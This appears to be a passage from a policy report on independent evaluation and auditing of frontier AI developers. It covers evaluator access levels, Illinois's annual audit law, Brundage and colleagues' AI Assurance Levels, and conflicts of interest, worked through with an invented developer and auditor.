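An evaluator who can train the model and study its safety filters will also learn how to defeat them, and could sell or leak that knowledge. Charnock and colleagues add that people who examine several companies' models may unintentionally carry know-how from one company to another. They think developers can probably control these risks with temporary accounts, supervised work on site, and interfaces that let evaluators study a model's internals without copying it. These safeguards take staff time, and some are awkward to use. Secure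 enclaves, for instance, still need all parties online at once.

The researchers' matching of the levels to the code is their interpretation and does not bind the AI Office. The lowest standard is also partly circular, because the code defines best practice as the methods that developers of these models accept as best. If those developers all accepted that evaluators should see very little, that might count as best practice.

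The levels also combine aspects of access that don't always go together. For its November 2026 assessment, METR saw a great deal of Anthropic's internal data, but it was studying the pace of research, which access to one model's internals would not have revealed. A label like AL2 would describe that access poorly. Charnock and colleagues also treat model access, information and time as separate scales, and readers would learn more from a rating on each than from a single level.

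### Illinois's yearly audits

Illinois became the third US state to regulate large AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York also require safety frameworks and incident reports, but Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

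The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* imposes the audit duty on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks and public reporting. For example, if Alder, the invented developer from earlier sections, promised in its framework to test every model for cyberattack skills, the auditor would check that it did. The auditor does not have to repeat the tests or see a model before release. A developer must publish how far outside evaluators took part in assessing each new model, but it can report that none did. Giving an unreleased model to evaluators does not count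 as deploying it, so early tests do not trigger the duty to publish.

An auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the findings. The General Assembly didn't define "financial interest", although much depends on the definition.

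The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes under the law. But the developer can require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises, take no copies and keep no notes. These limits protect Alder's secrets, but an auditor without notes will find it hard to defend a disputed finding six months later.

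The audit report has to include:

- whether the developer substantially complied, and any material deviations
- a detailed assessment of its internal controls
- the names of the people who did the audit, and any conflicts of interest they had
- the methods used and the kinds of information examined

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. It may remove only what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must also describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It has no right to suppress the whole report, as Anthropic had under its earlier agreements with METR.

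But the developer makes the redactions itself, and Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general are entitled only to the redacted version. An official who suspects that a redaction hides something embarrassing has no clear right under the audit provisions to see the redacted text. In the EU, the regulator normally gets the developer's report in full.

Large developers must send the state summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The public doesn't see these summaries, and only officials with a specific need to know may read them, so the law requires a need-to-know rule like METR's.

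Illinois's penalties are small. A developer that skips its audit faces a fine of at most $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.002% of revenue, while the EU could fine it up to 3%, or $1.5 billion. Bad publicity might cost a developer more than the Illinois fine. The Illinois law sets no penalty for an auditor who hides a conflict of interest.

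### How certain is an audit?

A report that finds "substantial compliance" might rest on a week with the developer's own files or on months of independent checks. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell the difference. Imagine that Alder ran a weapons test twice and kept only the better result in its files:

- **AAL-1:** The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly examines a particular system. They would probably see one good result and accept it.
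- **AAL-2:** The auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the company as a whole. They might find the second run in records of computing use, or hear about it from staff.
- **AAL-3:** The auditor takes still less for granted, and has a better chance of finding the missing result even if staff keep quiet.
- **AAL-4:** The auditor can rule out significant deception by the company, including a hidden test.

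In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1, which they regarded as the best of current practice, as a starting point for frontier AI in general. They wanted the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon, and judged the top two levels not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol seems to fit AAL-1, since it concerned one model and relied on OpenAI's answers. METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which used internal data and staff interviews, comes closer to AAL-2.

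An Illinois audit would resemble AAL-2 in scope, because it covers the whole company's controls. It is less clear how certain its conclusions must be. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the standards for auditing AI companies are still at an early stage, so a careful auditor and a superficial one could both argue that they had met them.

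Brundage and colleagues find that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains, partly because those fields have established institutions for checking. In the United States, a public board called the PCAOB inspects the firms that audit listed companies and can punish them for poor work. Nobody does this for AI evaluators, so Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, whereas Illinois lets a developer choose a new auditor every year.

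AI systems also change faster than financial accounts. Brundage and colleagues note that an audit finding can become misleading within weeks, and suggest that it state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them fails. An annual audit can't keep up with a company that releases a model every two months. They recommend adding reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and automated checks in between.

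Developers might object that it is too early to compare AI evaluation with older industries, because accountants had decades to agree on their standards and a detailed rule written now could preserve a bad test. This is a good argument against writing the content of evaluations into law, but a weaker one against rules on who may own shares in whom, which other industries worked out long ago.

### A former employee with shares

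Suppose that Nora worked at Alder for three years, left last spring and still holds Alder shares worth $200,000. She knows Alder's systems well, and Alder would like her to examine them. Whether she may do so depends on how she works:

| Situation | EU code | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|
| Nora works alone | depends on whether her shares make her financially dependent on Alder | barred |
| Nora works for the testing firm Birch | depends largely on Birch's conflict-of-interest policy | unclear, but the report must list the conflict |
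| Nora has sold her shares | probably allowed | allowed |
| Birch earns 60% of its income from Alder | probably not independent | allowed, if its pay doesn't depend on the findings |

If Nora works alone in Illinois, she is the auditor and her shares give her a financial interest in Alder, so Alder can't hire her. The EU code is less strict. She is arguably dependent on Alder if the shares are most of her savings, but they may not matter if she is a millionaire.

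If Nora works for Birch, the auditor under the Illinois law is Birch. Birch owns no part of Alder, so on a literal reading she can join the audit team as long as the report names her and discloses her shares. But the law also refers to accepted auditing standards, which could be grounds for excluding her. Under US rules for listed companies, an accounting firm isn't independent if a member of the audit team owns shares in the client. An Illinois court might apply the same principle to AI audits, but until one does, Alder and Birch can choose the reading that lets Nora join.

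Under the EU code, Birch would need a suitable policy on conflicts of interest. If it copied Apollo's policy, Nora would have to stay out of the evaluation, but she could take part under a policy based on disclosure. Alder would also have to explain to the AI Office why it chose Birch, but the explanation has to cover only expertise, information security and confidentiality. The office would learn about Nora's shares only if somebody volunteered the information or the office asked.

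Birch's contract with Alder may be a bigger problem than Nora's shares. Nora would lose $10,000 if a harsh report lowered Alder's share price by 5%, while Birch might lose a contract worth $2 million a year. Illinois's ban on financial interests would cover Nora's shares if she worked alone, but the law expressly lets Alder pay Birch. The EU's test of dependence is better suited to Birch's contract, but it sets no threshold, so Birch could argue that getting even 60% of its income from Alder doesn't make it dependent.

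Once Nora sells her shares, neither set of rules clearly stops her from examining her old team's work the next day. She may have designed the safeguards she is now judging, or hope to work there again. Brundage and colleagues' waiting period would apply to her, but the auditors would lose her expertise for a while. A rule like the American heart associations' would instead let her advise the audit team without signing its findings.
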